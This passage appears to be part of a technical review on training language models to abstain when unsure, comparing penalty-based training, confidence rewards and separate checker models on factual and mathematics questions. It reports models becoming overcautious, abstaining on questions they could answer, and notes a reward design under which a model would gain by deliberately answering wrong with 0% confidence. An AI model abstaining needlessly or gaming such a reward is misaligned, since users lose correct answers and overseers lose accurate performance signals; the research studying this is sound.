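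The same reasoning may explain why Wu, Liu and colleagues' model is too cautious. When *t* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average penalty, *t*/(1 − *t*), is infinite, because the penalty grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. A model that ignored the threshold would therefore score best by never answering.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to imitate examples that answered only when the model's adjusted confidence was above the threshold. Trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. At that last threshold, which it had not been trained on, it still scored no better than constant abstention. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt was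 enough to make the model answer 93% of questions. Qwen2.5 7B, trained on two thresholds, did beat constant abstention at 0.75.

### Rewarding the confidence a model states

A model trained to state its confidence doesn't need to apply a threshold itself, because a program can do that afterwards. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-4B to give a confidence with each answer, and rewarded it with correctness minus the Brier score, which is the average over every error penalty. It got 39.5% of 100 very hard mathematics problems right, compared with 36.1% for a copy trained on correctness alone, so the confidence training did not lower its accuracy on them. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the copy.

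They then tested the model on SimpleQA without training it on factual questions. The same measure was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for both the original model and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the skill had carried over from mathematics to facts. Wu, Liu and colleagues also describe the model's calibration error as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Its error of 0.46 was close to Gemini's 0.45 but higher than Grok 4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10.

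The model was still far too confident. It got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its correctness minus its Brier score was −0.28, whereas a program that gave every answer 0% confidence would have scored 0. With a threshold of 50%, the model would have answered at least 40% of the questions wrong.

The balance between correctness and the Brier score matters in training. Suppose the reward is *a* times correctness minus *b* times the Brier score. A model that states its true confidence *p* earns

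*ap* − *bp*(1 − *p*)

on average. If *b* is larger than *a*, this falls as *p* rises from 0, so on a hard question the model would earn more by making sure its answer was wrong and saying 0%. *Abstention as an Action* likewise concludes that correctness must carry the greater weight.

Damani and colleagues (2026) also reward correctness and calibrated confidence together. Mohamadi and colleagues used MATH to compare their own version of that method with reinforced hesitation, which trains a separate copy of the model for each error penalty. At a penalty of 1, the results were close. The confidence model got 87.3% right and 7.4% wrong after a program applied the threshold, and the copy trained for that penalty got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong. At a penalty of 10, the confidence model got only 42.7% right, against 62.9% for the specialised copy, with almost the same share of errors. Training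 for one penalty therefore had a large advantage only when the penalty was very high. Mohamadi and colleagues proposed reinforced hesitation themselves, and their comparison sets one confidence model against several specialised copies.

### Training a separate checker

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, asked whether a developer should train the answering model at all. They used Qwen3-14B and short questions from TriviaQA. A right answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong answer lost *t* and an abstention earned 0. This is the same as giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, then subtracting *t* from every score.

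The researchers trained four versions of the answering model, three times each, on thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. They also left the original model unchanged and trained a separate copy of it as a checker, to judge from a question and a proposed answer whether the answer was right. A program released the answer only if the checker's adjusted confidence was above the threshold.

The table gives averages at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used to train the answering models. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions that was not used in training.

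| Method | Answered on TriviaQA | Wrong among those answers | Score on TriviaQA | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Trained to answer or abstain, penalty fixed | 46% | 31% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| Trained to answer or abstain, penalty matches the threshold | 28% | 22% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model, filtered by its own adjusted confidence | 20% | 23% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
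| Original model, filtered by the trained checker | 31% | 15% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Constant abstention | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Training the answering model made it much more cautious. The version with the matching penalty gave about 6 wrong answers per 100 trivia questions, down from 34, but its right answers fell from 45 to about 22. The checker kept about 26 right answers with fewer than 5 wrong ones. Training the checker also took far less computing. Its three runs took under two hours in total, while the 12 runs on the answering model took almost 24 hours.

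Results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues couldn't tell whether matching the penalty to the threshold helped. The trained models also barely responded to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions they answered by about two points, including in the version whose penalty never changed. Each run used only 504 questions, so a run with more questions might do better.

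The evidence that penalties help at all is stronger. In an earlier phase, Terven and colleagues trained copies of three models with either a binary reward or one that deducted points for errors. On new questions at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, the copies trained with the penalty scored 0.13 to 0.45 points higher per question, for all three models and on both question sets. This agrees with the comparison by Wei, Yang and colleagues.

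Grading errors can also undermine such training. Terven and colleagues marked an answer right only if it exactly matched one on a list of accepted answers. In a reviewed sample of 150 replies, 40 of the 62 that the program had marked wrong were right. The researchers had chosen the sample to cover particular kinds of case, so this isn't the overall error rate. A model that loses points for right answers learns to abstain on questions it could answer correctly, and a larger penalty strengthens this effect.

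No method scored better on NQ-Open than always abstaining. The checker still ranked answers better than the original model's own confidence did, but it had learned its confidence levels from trivia questions, and it accepted too many wrong answers on NQ-Open.
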